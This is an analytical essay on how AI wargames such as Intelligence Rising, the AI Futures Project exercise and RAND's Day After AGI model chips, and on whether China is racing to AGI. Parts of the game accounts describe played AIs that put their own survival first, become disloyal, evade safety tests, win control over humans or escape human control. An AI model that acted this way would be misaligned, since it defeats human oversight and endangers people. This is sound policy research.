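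| Outcome or recommendation | Win, then offer China a deal | Tighten controls and stop distillation | Deter any bid for dominance, then proceed slowly together | Agree on a slowdown until 2040 | Triple Europe's share |

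## How tabletop exercises represent chips, and what happens in play

A scenario's writer decides whether a country with ten times its rival's compute will bargain or race. In a tabletop exercise the players decide, but the designers still have to write rules for how a side gains and loses chips and how chips improve its AI. Some designers track each project's share of the world's compute, while others include chips in a general score for research ability or leave them out.

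### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising grew out of a free-form role-playing exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of a later version, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

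Typically, four teams of two or three people play the American government, the Chinese government, an American technology company such as Alphabet and a Chinese one such as Tencent. Each turn represents two years. The teams choose their moves without knowing the others' choices, and can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, often by rolling dice.

Each turn, a team can take two policy actions of any kind the players think of, from recruiting foreign researchers to blockading an island. The actions draw on the team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power. The team also divides its "AI R&D capacity" among projects on a technology tree, where each discovery makes new products and further research possible. "Radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top of the tree. A team that deploys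 it rolls dice to learn whether it is safe.

The game scores chips as part of R&D capacity, together with researchers and data, so a team that is short of chips can make up for it completely by hiring. This treats labor and compute as perfect substitutes, which makes them more interchangeable than even the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests. The design made more sense in 2019, when the leading companies seemed to be ahead mostly because of their researchers. Players have since fought over compute in most games, and the facilitators added a rule specifically for compute at one participant's request.

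Teams increase their capacity by opening research centers abroad, issuing visas to researchers or investing in chip factories. They can also reduce a rival's capacity by cutting off its chips, usually by targeting Taiwan. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized TSMC's factories. American companies then had to rely on factories elsewhere, while China gained compute if it could restart production. These disruptions slowed AI progress but didn't stop it, and made the world less stable even when the fighting stayed contained.

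Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Late in a game, one bloc often led in research and the other in cyber power, so a successful theft in the last turn could transform the race. This makes the theft in *AI 2027* somewhat more plausible, but cyber power is one of only a few scores that players can spend, which may encourage them to hack.

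The rules also affect how easily each country can centralize. The Chinese government and company usually act as a single team from the start. An American team that tries to nationalize a company has to pass extra checks, which represent lawsuits or opposition in Congress. American players therefore tend to form partnerships in which the company still decides whether to deploy its AI. The White House uses the Defense Production Act in *AI 2027*, but American players very rarely do.

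#### How the games end

Several teams often reach transformative AI in the final turn. Each team rolls separately to determine whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system leads to a bad outcome for everyone. In quite a few games, the second-place bloc attacked the leader before the leader could deploy its AI, but military conflict never improved the outcome.

The simultaneous finishes may reflect the length of a turn as much as the closeness of the race. A developer that is two months behind, like DeepCent, will usually reach a given technology in the same two-year turn as the leader, so the game can't show whether a two-month lead is long enough for a pause.

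No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. If the games were independent tests, zero delays in 43 games would suggest that such players choose to wait less than about 7% of the time. But deployment ends the game and a team that waits may run out of turns, whereas a real company would still exist after either choice.

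Running the games made Gruetzemacher and colleagues much more worried that a country losing the race would start a war. It also made them more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

#### One game in detail

In one online game that the players later wrote up, the American team spent six years negotiating the "Singapore Agreement", under which governments and companies would stop most research into more capable AI. China's player, who had played before, secretly built up cyber power during the talks. This player posted a redraft that left out a promise not to hack, which would have reduced China's cyber power by one point, and the American player signed without noticing.

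China was soon close to a decisive advantage in cyber power. To prevent this, the Americans agreed to ignore Alphabet's research on cyber weapons, which was in breach of the agreement. Alphabet also openly researched human-level AI. China used three points of hard power and seven of cyber power to attack Alphabet's servers and its headquarters in California. The attack left Alphabet with one point of talent for its attempt at AGI, and the roll failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China's cyber forces were too dispersed to destroy. China then spent years checking its own AI and succeeded on a ten-sided die roll that determined whether it was safe.

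Chips played almost no part in this story because talent represented everything a company needs for research. If the game had counted chips separately, the game master would also have had to work out how many of Alphabet's data centers worldwide survived the attack.

A single ruling may also have changed the result. Alphabet's player wanted to do the research in secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked. The game master later wrote that dice should have decided whether the research stayed secret, but the move had come as a surprise. The American player had about two minutes to respond to Alphabet's breach, and only afterwards thought of using the military to stop it.

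### The AI Futures Project's exercise

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session of the AI Futures Project's game with about a dozen players. One played the American president, another played the president's chief of staff, and another represented the whole AI safety community. Each round took half an hour and covered a few months of the story. AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, and a facilitator from the project guided events.

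Adler played the AI. Dice rolls at the start gave it values that weren't hostile but put its own survival ahead of the good of humanity. As the rounds passed, it became more capable, including at training its successors. Adler points out that the exercise is limited because a human player can't think of the plans a superintelligence would.

Compute determines how many copies of an AI there are, so the AI player can do more when the company running the AI has more chips. In one session, the AIs running in the leading American company's data centers made up 20% of the world's total at the start and slightly more than 50% at one point. These shares are very close to OpenBrain's shares of world compute before and after the merger in *AI 2027*. The five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. Copies with different instructions can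 have different goals, and in that session some of them came into conflict.

Chips have a more direct role in this arrangement than in Intelligence Rising. A company that gains compute gets more AI workers, but if those workers are disloyal, it also strengthens its opponent.

The AI Futures Project reports that most runs end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen every time, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs have escalated to a third world war. In some runs, the governments do so little that the leading company ends up with most of the power.

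#### A cautious America and a cautious China

One player has described two sessions with opposite results. In the first, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, much as in Plan A, and the humans won easily.

In the second session, China was the competent and worried country. It considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts would. This time the AIs won easily.

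The player attributes the difference largely to bargaining power. If negotiations fail, the United States can fall back on its compute advantage and will probably win the race, though with some risk that AI takes over. China would therefore accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. In the first session, even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second, China had little to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about the risk of a takeover. Being ahead on safety and putting all its resources into closing the compute gap would not have changed that.

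China also had little time, since the session began about nine months before superintelligence. At the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, Huawei would make about 660,000 H100e in nine months, less than 2% of the roughly 37 million the United States may have at the end of 2026. Industrial policy could not close the gap that quickly, so China's only options were diplomacy, theft and force. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively and pushed for a deal earlier, and he wants to try the setup again.

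The two sessions are weak evidence that compute decided the outcomes. If humans had an even chance of winning regardless of which country was cautious, this pair of results would still occur a quarter of the time. The AI's goals, which the AI player draws at random, may also have mattered. In the second session, the AI sought great power within some ethical limits. American companies' safety tests missed this because they were mainly designed to detect flagrant misbehavior. The AIs were also very persuasive, perhaps more so than real ones will be.

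Neither account suggests that the designers varied the compute gap from session to session. To find out how much the gap matters, they could give a cautious China half of America's compute and leave everything else the same.

#### When old chips disappear

The second session also showed how a war could make Taiwan more important. Conventional missiles destroyed data centers containing much of the world's compute. Taiwan was the main source of new chips, so each month of its production was immediately larger relative to the compute that remained.

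In Dean's forecasts, chipmakers produce 60 million H100e in 2027, or about 5 million a month, and the world has roughly 70 million in August. One month's output would normally add 7% to the total. If missiles destroyed 80% of the existing chips, 14 million would be left, and a month's output would add 36%. Whoever controlled Taiwan's factories could then overtake a country with a large prewar lead within months, if the factories kept working.

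*AI 2027* has no such attack on data centers, and the chip counts in its supplements only rise. The players found the effect by taking actions that the scenario leaves out, though an author could have worked it out without a game.

Another group adapted the exercise to study animal welfare, starting the story in 2029. Its players included campaigners, meat companies and funders as well as governments and AI companies. In a session in September 2025, the United States tightened its chip controls, China made more of its own chips and bought components from the European Union, and a pause agreement soon collapsed. The two countries ended up close to war, as they had in an earlier session. The endings may have been similar, despite the new players and subject, because great powers are likely to clash over AI, or because the new version kept too much of the old one.

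### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

In RAND's exercises, all 10 to 16 participants are on the same side, and nobody plays China. In a typical session, they play senior American officials advising the president, while a facilitator plays the national security advisor. The session lasts two hours and has two turns. RAND writes both turns in advance, so participants' advice in the first can't change how many chips anyone has in the second.

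*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

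Participants had to judge whether either claim was credible. The supply of chips would have been a good reason to doubt the first. By Aschenbrenner's estimate of data-center costs, a $200 billion building program would include $100–120 billion of chips, eight to ten times Huawei's expected AI chip sales for 2026. China would have to smuggle, import or rent most of the rest, or spend the money on something else. The announced sum is therefore a poor guide to how fast such a program could move.

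When participants discussed what was holding American companies back, they often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations. They also looked for ways to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. They wanted a framework for the government to work with AI companies as the technology became more powerful, which is a much milder form of centralization than taking chips from several companies and giving them to one.

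Predd and colleagues found that recommendations depended mostly on what participants already believed. People who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive measures, even if these could destabilize relations with China. People who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold China back. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

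All the participants faced the same crisis, so differences in the number of chips can't explain why they disagreed. The exercise is better evidence of how American experts reason than of what a given compute gap would lead to.

A later report, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), covers four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, which has little to do with chips. Participants had to respond to a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted to cooperate with China to contain it. They couldn't easily do both, so their response depended on finding out who or what was behind the attack. The same problem could arise in a chip race, because a government whose data centers suddenly failed might not know whether to blame a rival,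 its own AI or an accident.

RAND also has a two-player game, Breakwater, about how the US–China rivalry over AI could become unstable. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* studies a similar problem using mathematical game theory, without human players. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. In this version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike each make the situation worse.

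Unlike a played game, a model of this kind lets anyone change a single assumption, such as the reward for getting AGI first, and recalculate the result while everything else stays the same. But the two sides can only choose from the moves the author gave them, so no player could surprise the author by attacking a company's headquarters or leaving a clause out of a treaty.

### What a played game can show

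In every played game, somebody has to decide what an action achieves, and this is hardest when the game has no limits on resources. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, an essay by a game designer, describes a test of The Endgame in which about 40 people represented AI companies, investors, governments and the public. Players could attempt anything the game master would allow. They couldn't tell whether they could simply build new chip factories in the Texas desert, or whether they could also do something else in the same turn. The United States and China went to war early in the game.

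The designer's proposed solution is to limit companies' actions with five resources: fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital. A company with plenty of money might then have to wait for chips, and one with plenty of chips might have nowhere to plug them in. None of the games described here makes all of these distinctions:

| Game | How it represents chips | How that can change during play | Who decides results |
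|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Part of a team's R&D capacity | Investment, blockades, invasion | Facilitator, often with dice |
| AI Futures Project's exercise | Share of the world's AIs | Players' actions, including missile strikes | Facilitator; dice set the AI's values |
| Two Moonshots | A matter for discussion | It can't, because RAND writes both turns in advance | Nobody; participants only give advice |
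| The Endgame | No count | Players declare what they are building | Game master |

Even when a game tracks chip counts, the facilitator has to decide how many chips a missile strike destroys or how soon an occupied factory can reopen. Someone who had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures Project's game wrote in response to the essay that the two were fairly similar. In both, this player wanted accurate responses to creative strategies, but the game master had time only for quick decisions.

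The facilitators of Intelligence Rising acknowledge a similar problem. The three designed the game, ran it and wrote the study of it. They differed in how they handled important events such as nationalization, and they filled out a record for only 17 of the 43 games, so many of their findings rest on memory. Some findings also follow directly from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that governments usually react too slowly to AI, but they had built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

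#### Who plays China

The players may matter as much as the rules. Of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, 34 took place in Europe or the United States, eight were fully remote and one was in Singapore. Five games were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance.

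Players like these portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. The facilitators noticed that even Americans had trouble switching between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. Western players are unlikely to portray China's leaders any better, so the games are better evidence of what these players expect of China than of what it would do.

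RAND has recruited more people with direct experience. In the Robot Insurgency runs, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former American government officials, ranging from one in the third run to all 11 participants in the fourth. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so a difference between two runs could be due to the participants, the scenario changes or chance.

#### How many runs would be enough?

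Measuring the effect of the compute gap would take many more games. Suppose a cautious China secures a pause in 30% of games when the United States has ten times its compute, and in 70% when the United States has twice as much. Even with an effect that large, the designers would need about 24 games at each ratio for an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual statistical test. With 11 players and four hours per game, that is about 2,100 hours of players' time.

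By comparison, Girven reports that RAND held 52 sessions in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. The sessions covered nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six runs each. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations. RAND has mostly aimed for variety, but that many runs would be enough for a good experiment if it used one scenario and changed one number at a time.

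#### Exercises that feed their own scenario

More than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people informed the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. The scenario now gives the project's exercise its starting date, the stolen model, the pace of AI progress and, apparently, the leading company's 20% share of compute. If players then race, or merge American companies until one has half the world's compute, their choices don't independently confirm the scenario.

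Dean derived the chip counts from factory plans and estimates of companies' purchases, so they are not circular. The circularity affects the account of what people do with the chips. When a reader suggested strategies missing from the scenario, a member of the project answered that none of those strategies had come up in the project's wargames, but conceded that the players might have lacked imagination. Players who start from the same situation each time, with a facilitator who helped to write the story, may well miss the same strategies.

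The designers defend their exercises mainly as aids to thinking. The AI Futures Project says every run is different and that the game has helped its staff and many participants reason about AGI. The endings vary, so the starting figures don't force a single result. Girven describes RAND's goal as preparedness, not prediction. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when researchers don't yet know which factors matter or how they affect one another. They expect the American government to make much of its AI policy during crises, and want it to find out beforehand which plans and abilities it lacks.

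This is a good defense of a more modest use of games. One session is enough to show that a move is possible or that a government has no plan for it. The finding that Taiwan becomes more important after an attack on data centers is of this kind, and its usefulness doesn't depend on how often such attacks occur in play. But designers need repeated runs with leads of different sizes if they want to claim that a larger American lead makes war less likely or a deal easier.

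Comparing separately designed games is a partial check on the circularity. Intelligence Rising began years before *AI 2027*, and its players also stole models and fought over Taiwan, so the later scenario can't be the source of those results. But the game's American players almost never forced companies to merge, which is a reason to doubt that OpenBrain would get its rivals' chips as quickly as it does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, although the game's extra checks on nationalization made such a merger harder from the start.

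## What China specialists dispute about Beijing's aims

In *AI 2027*, China's leader decides in mid-2026 to merge the country's AI companies so it can catch up in the race to AGI. Many specialists doubt that China's leaders think this way. They argue that Beijing mostly wants businesses and public services to use AI, that private companies set the pace, and that the idea of a race to AGI is largely Western. This matters for the compute gap because, in the scenario, DeepCent gets within a factor of two of OpenBrain only by taking over other companies' chips.

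### The case that Beijing isn't racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They report that most of the government's influential advisers see current AI as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a large state project to build it. Economic reform was also moving away from nationalization. A 2024 party resolution led to a law in April 2025 promising private companies stronger protection.

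Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the real race is between American companies, which use the fear of Chinese AGI to ask for more power plants, less regulation and access to copyrighted data. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's chief lobbyist cited DeepSeek's success when asking the White House to cut regulation, and that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, warned that China would win if America burdened itself with unnecessary rules. The argument may still be true, even though the companies have an obvious interest in making it.

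Washington didn't fit the scenarios very well then either. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI policy, told Time that most of his colleagues thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely.

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. He describes how researchers first proposed restricting compute to prevent the misuse of AI in general, and how American officials then turned the idea against China. He worries that if each government comes to believe that the first to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage, either might attack the other's data centers, or China might move against Taiwan, even if nobody is close to AGI.

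Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects mainly to the timing in Anthropic's *2028* scenarios. Ding's reply in ChinAI, *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, points out that earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding expects organizations to need time to adopt AI too. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, they spent every Friday for a while cleaning up the AI's poor work.

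Ding also jokes that AGI has been two years away since 2017, but the joke looks weaker given the forecasts of November 2026. His argument about diffusion is stronger, though it applies more to Anthropic's scenarios than to *AI 2027*. Anthropic expects AI to change armies and economies by 2028, whereas in *AI 2027* OpenBrain gains its advantage by using AI inside one company. A ChinAI reader similarly complained that Ding hardly considers that AI might improve itself.

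### Plans and budgets

China's main AI policy is AI Plus, which the government announced in August 2025. According to a transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said the policy document mentions neither AGI nor chips. He said the government understands the importance of both but puts more emphasis on getting people to use AI. Transformer's *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire* describes a plan to bring AI into six critical sectors and transform industry within a decade. If it succeeds, it could help with an aging population, a property crisis and weak consumer confidence.

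The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI, but the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either human-level AI or simply "general-purpose AI". After the Politburo used the term in 2023, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily explained it as AI that can do several kinds of task. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that this explanation no longer works because the new plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose models. But the plan only encourages people to "explore pathways" toward AGI, and its summary doesn't mention the subject. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" means believing that AGI will arrive within years and is worth enormous investment.

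The budgets also looked small for a race. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate from early 2025 between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. They argue about figures like these:

| Investor | Commitment | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China, for the whole AI industry | $140 billion over five years | $28 billion |
| Alibaba, for cloud and AI hardware | $52.4 billion over three years | $17.5 billion |
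| Stargate | Intended spending | $100 billion |
| Amazon | Spending in 2024 | $77.8 billion |
| Microsoft | Spending in 2024 | $75.6 billion |
| Google | Spending in 2024 | $52.6 billion |

The Bank of China's money also covers robots, drones, biological manufacturing and new materials. When China's industry ministry offered funding for AGI, it grouped AGI with the metaverse and described data centers of 1,024 processors, about 1% the size of the largest American clusters.

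The Believer replies that China would build bigger clusters if export controls let it buy the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but their owners scattered them among small sites and left many underused. The Skeptic has the better argument, because China could have pooled the chips it already had, as it does in *AI 2027*, without buying more.

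ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic but said that if Beijing radically centralized resources and changed the tone of its official statements, that could signal a change in its aims. By late 2026 Chinese companies were spending far more, but there was no sign that the state had pooled their chips.

### What Chinese developers want

China's AI companies are more ambitious than its government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said, "Our destination is AGI." Moonshot's chief executive called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's ultimate goal. But Robin Li of Baidu said the best AI was still far from AGI and nobody knew how to get there. ChinaTalk concludes that "China" is too varied for anyone to say whether it is racing toward AGI.

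Many Chinese researchers also imagine a different route to AGI. Qian describes a loop in which an AI perceives the world, predicts the effects of its actions, acts through a robot and learns from the results. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that act in and adapt to the physical world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session Xi Jinping chaired. This approach suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. Qian thinks the chip shortage, the government's priorities and sincere belief have all helped shape it. If Beijing did start racing, it might spend much of the money on robots and the data they collect, and a site like Tianwan would be a less obvious investment.

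However, companies can automate AI research without calling it a race to AGI. In September 2025 a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported that its AI had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its competitors see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". It describes Chinese companies as starting to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

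People who think China is already racing can therefore find better evidence in its companies' work than in its government's plans. Qian warns against judging China's efforts by how often official documents mention AGI. This warning also weakens Gong's point about AI Plus, because an adoption policy can omit AGI while companies work toward it. Those companies have good commercial reasons to automate programming whatever Beijing wants.

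### What China's leaders have said

In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The leadership paid more public attention to AI in 2026, and in July Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* (Ma 2026) reported that Xi called for more help for poorer countries in using AI, wanted AI to be "secure and controllable", and objected to governments stretching the idea of national security. In September, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei 2026) described Chinese officials as focused on spreading AI through the economy in ways they can monitor and steer.

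Xi met Trump later that month. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, Xi offered to continue a dialogue on AI and to work together against its misuse. The White House said the two leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The change of term doesn't show that either leader expects superintelligence soon.

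In mid-November, an article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The article didn't recommend slowing down. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

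Days later, on November 19, Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the Treasury secretary, the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI.

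These statements fit the specialists' picture of a cautious government, but they don't rule out a race. A leader who considered AGI decisive would also want to keep it under control and would have no reason to announce a crash program. The Qiushi article gives the scenarios some support, because people who worry about an intelligence explosion must think one is possible. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders fear losing control of AI and keep racing anyway. The real government's concern about extreme risks has so far led to talks, and there is no public evidence that it has led to a merger.

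### Where the scenarios may underrate China

Other critics accept that China is competing but think *AI 2027* underestimates it. Electricity is their most common example. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes hardware as the clearest American advantage but China's lead in energy as growing. Triolo likewise considers China's long-term energy planning a major advantage in using AI on a large scale.

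The AI Futures Project replies that a country needs the electricity only after it has the chips. This is a good answer for the next few years. China is on course to have about 3.4 million H100e at home at the end of 2026. They would need less than 3 gigawatts at 830 watts each, the average in Dean's forecast for 2025, or about 6 gigawatts if Chinese chips used twice as much power. China can easily supply that, and having spare power stations won't get it more chips.

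By the 2030s, energy could matter much more. The forecast for *Europe 2031* implies that American AI chips will need roughly 255 gigawatts in 2031, more than twice what Aschenbrenner expected a trillion-dollar cluster to use. If American companies couldn't get that much power, they couldn't run some of their chips, and China's power surplus would start to close the gap.

China's engineers are another possible advantage. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project doubts that talent can give China a lasting lead in algorithms, because companies learn from each other's papers, models and former employees. It also thinks people overestimated DeepSeek's efficiency. Early reports put the cost of training its model at $6 million, but a later analysis estimated the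 company's real costs at $1.6 billion.

Gul's argument also counts against the merger in *AI 2027*. If China's strength comes from having many competing developers, putting their best researchers and chips into one project might reduce that strength. The merged project would run larger experiments but would probably try fewer approaches.

Specialists disagree about manufacturing and adoption too. JPMorganChase thinks China is betting that cheap models, wide use and AI in physical machines will matter more than having the best model. American Affairs suggests China may sincerely believe in this strategy, rather than settling for it because it is short of chips. But Ding doubts that China is especially good at adoption. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies such as Alibaba. If Ding is right, China could fall behind in both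 building and using AI.

The last argument is that China will replace American chips faster than the scenarios assume. Triolo expects the pressure on Chinese companies to ease as domestic production grows, and notes that some supporters of export controls now think the controls may take a decade to give American developers a clear advantage. Evidence from 2026 points the other way for now, since Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. But Ding's point about timing still matters, because if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, controls that push China to build its own chip industry could do the United States more harm than good.

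### How Chinese readers received AI 2027

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines the Chinese response to the scenario for clues to Beijing's thinking. Its researchers searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and used an AI research tool to find more coverage. They analyzed nine items, most from April 4–7, 2025, the first days after the scenario was published.

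Two mainstream outlets, Sina Finance and The Paper, ran an article that gave a timeline of the scenario with every reference to China removed. Three other items also left out the US–China rivalry. One was a 46-minute excerpt, with Chinese subtitles, from a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, and it stopped before the part called "Race with China". Smaller outlets were bolder. One blogger called the scenario science fiction and then described the theft, the rivalry and even Taiwan, though only 24 people had viewed the post two weeks later.

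The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread had about 155,000 views and at least 36 answers. Some people took the forecast seriously because of Kokotajlo's record. Others called it "semi-science fiction" or suspected it was meant to influence American policy, and many objected to its portrayal of China as the antagonist. A blogger on Tencent News responded to the line about China waking up in mid-2026 by asking whether it hadn't already done so.

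People in China could open the *AI 2027* website without special software, even though one of its endings includes a coup against the Communist Party. The researchers suggest that if Beijing came to see AGI as a national security issue, it might block foreign forecasts more consistently, control domestic discussion more tightly and issue an official line.

The evidence for this idea is thin. Chinese censors concentrate on material that could mobilize large numbers of people, and most of these posts had tiny audiences, so the government might have ignored them whatever it thought of AGI. The researchers also couldn't tell whether writers, editors or officials had removed the references to China. Nine items from April 2025 can't show what Beijing thought in 2026, so someone would have to repeat the search to find a change.

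### The replies to the specialists

One reply to the specialists is that *AI 2027* doesn't have China racing in 2025. In the scenario, China changes course only in mid-2026, so most of the evidence from The Wire China and ChinaTalk is consistent with it. This was a good answer when the specialists wrote, but by December 2026, mid-2026 had passed without any sign of a merger.

China's reaction might depend on AI progress rather than the calendar. The AI Futures Project found that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's mid-2026 events would happen in early 2027, and China wouldn't be late yet. But the group's November 2026 estimate put actual progress about five months ahead of the scenario. By that measure, China should have begun centralizing around the start of 2026.

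The AI Futures Project agrees with its critics about longer timelines. The group expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if the United States kept enforcing its chip controls badly. That date now looks too early, because the compute gap has widened since 2025 and Chinese chipmakers are short of memory. A long delay before AGI would still give China time to solve these problems. The shorter forecasts of November 2026 make the long-timeline argument less relevant to the group's own predictions, but people who reject those forecasts have good reason to take it seriously.

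Lifland's general defense of scenarios also applies here, because a scenario needs only a plausible path. Triolo, one of the sharpest critics, describes such a path in The Cairo Review. China's state planning commission and the US Commerce Department could each decide that the race had come down to one or two companies and give them the best access to chips. This could happen quickly if either government thought the other was pulling ahead.

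The two-month lead in *AI 2027* is a poor basis for predicting how much time an American company would have unless there is evidence that Beijing will probably centralize. Centralization is plausible, though, so it is reasonable to ask what would follow from it.

### If China never centralizes

Suppose Beijing keeps its present policy and the leading American company has 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2027. China might use about 8% if the new American rule on overseas data centers works. The table shows what happens if different fractions of that 8% go to one Chinese developer. The speed advantage is extrapolated from Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses, which imply that a developer with twice the compute progresses 1.65 times as fast.

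| Chinese leader's part of China's compute | Share of world compute | Compute gap | American speed advantage | Slowest American speed that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds, after a merger | 5.3% | 3.8 to 1 | 2.6 times | 39% |
| A quarter | 2% | 10 to 1 | 5.2 times | 19% |
| A tenth | 0.8% | 25 to 1 | 10 times | 10% |

Without a merger, an American leader could put roughly 80–90% of its research effort into safety without losing ground. These numbers rest on rough guesses, especially for gaps this large. Chinese companies also learn from American research and copy American models' outputs without any order from Beijing. As long as they could keep doing so, China's best models would stay closer than the table suggests.

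Theft would matter less. A government that didn't think AGI would be decisive would have less reason to risk a major operation to steal one model. If it did steal Agent-2, it would have to give the model to a company with far fewer chips than DeepCent. If that company had a tenth of OpenBrain's compute and the stolen model tripled OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, the company would advance at about 40% of OpenBrain's overall pace and be five months behind after eight months. With half of OpenBrain's compute, it would be a little over two months behind.

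If Beijing isn't trying to reach AGI first, the argument for racing is much weaker. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026) summarizes a common argument in AI safety discussions: America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The premise that China won't slow down would be doubtful if Beijing isn't racing. The premise that America can't slow down unless China does is also doubtful, because with a ten-to-one lead in compute, the United States could slow down a good deal by itself. In *AI 2027*, the committee members who want to keep using Agent-4 would lose their best argument.

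They would still worry about OpenBrain's American competitors, which would be its closest rivals without DeepCent. The White House would also have less reason to merge these companies into one project. OpenBrain's executives could still argue that a pause would let another company win. Agent-4 would be just as disloyal, because its goals come from OpenBrain's training.

But this kind of race is easier to stop, because Congress could require every American developer to slow down at the same time, without a treaty or inspections in China. Its members would pass such a law only if they believed China wasn't about to overtake the United States. Triolo thinks what each government believes about the other may matter more than who is really ahead.
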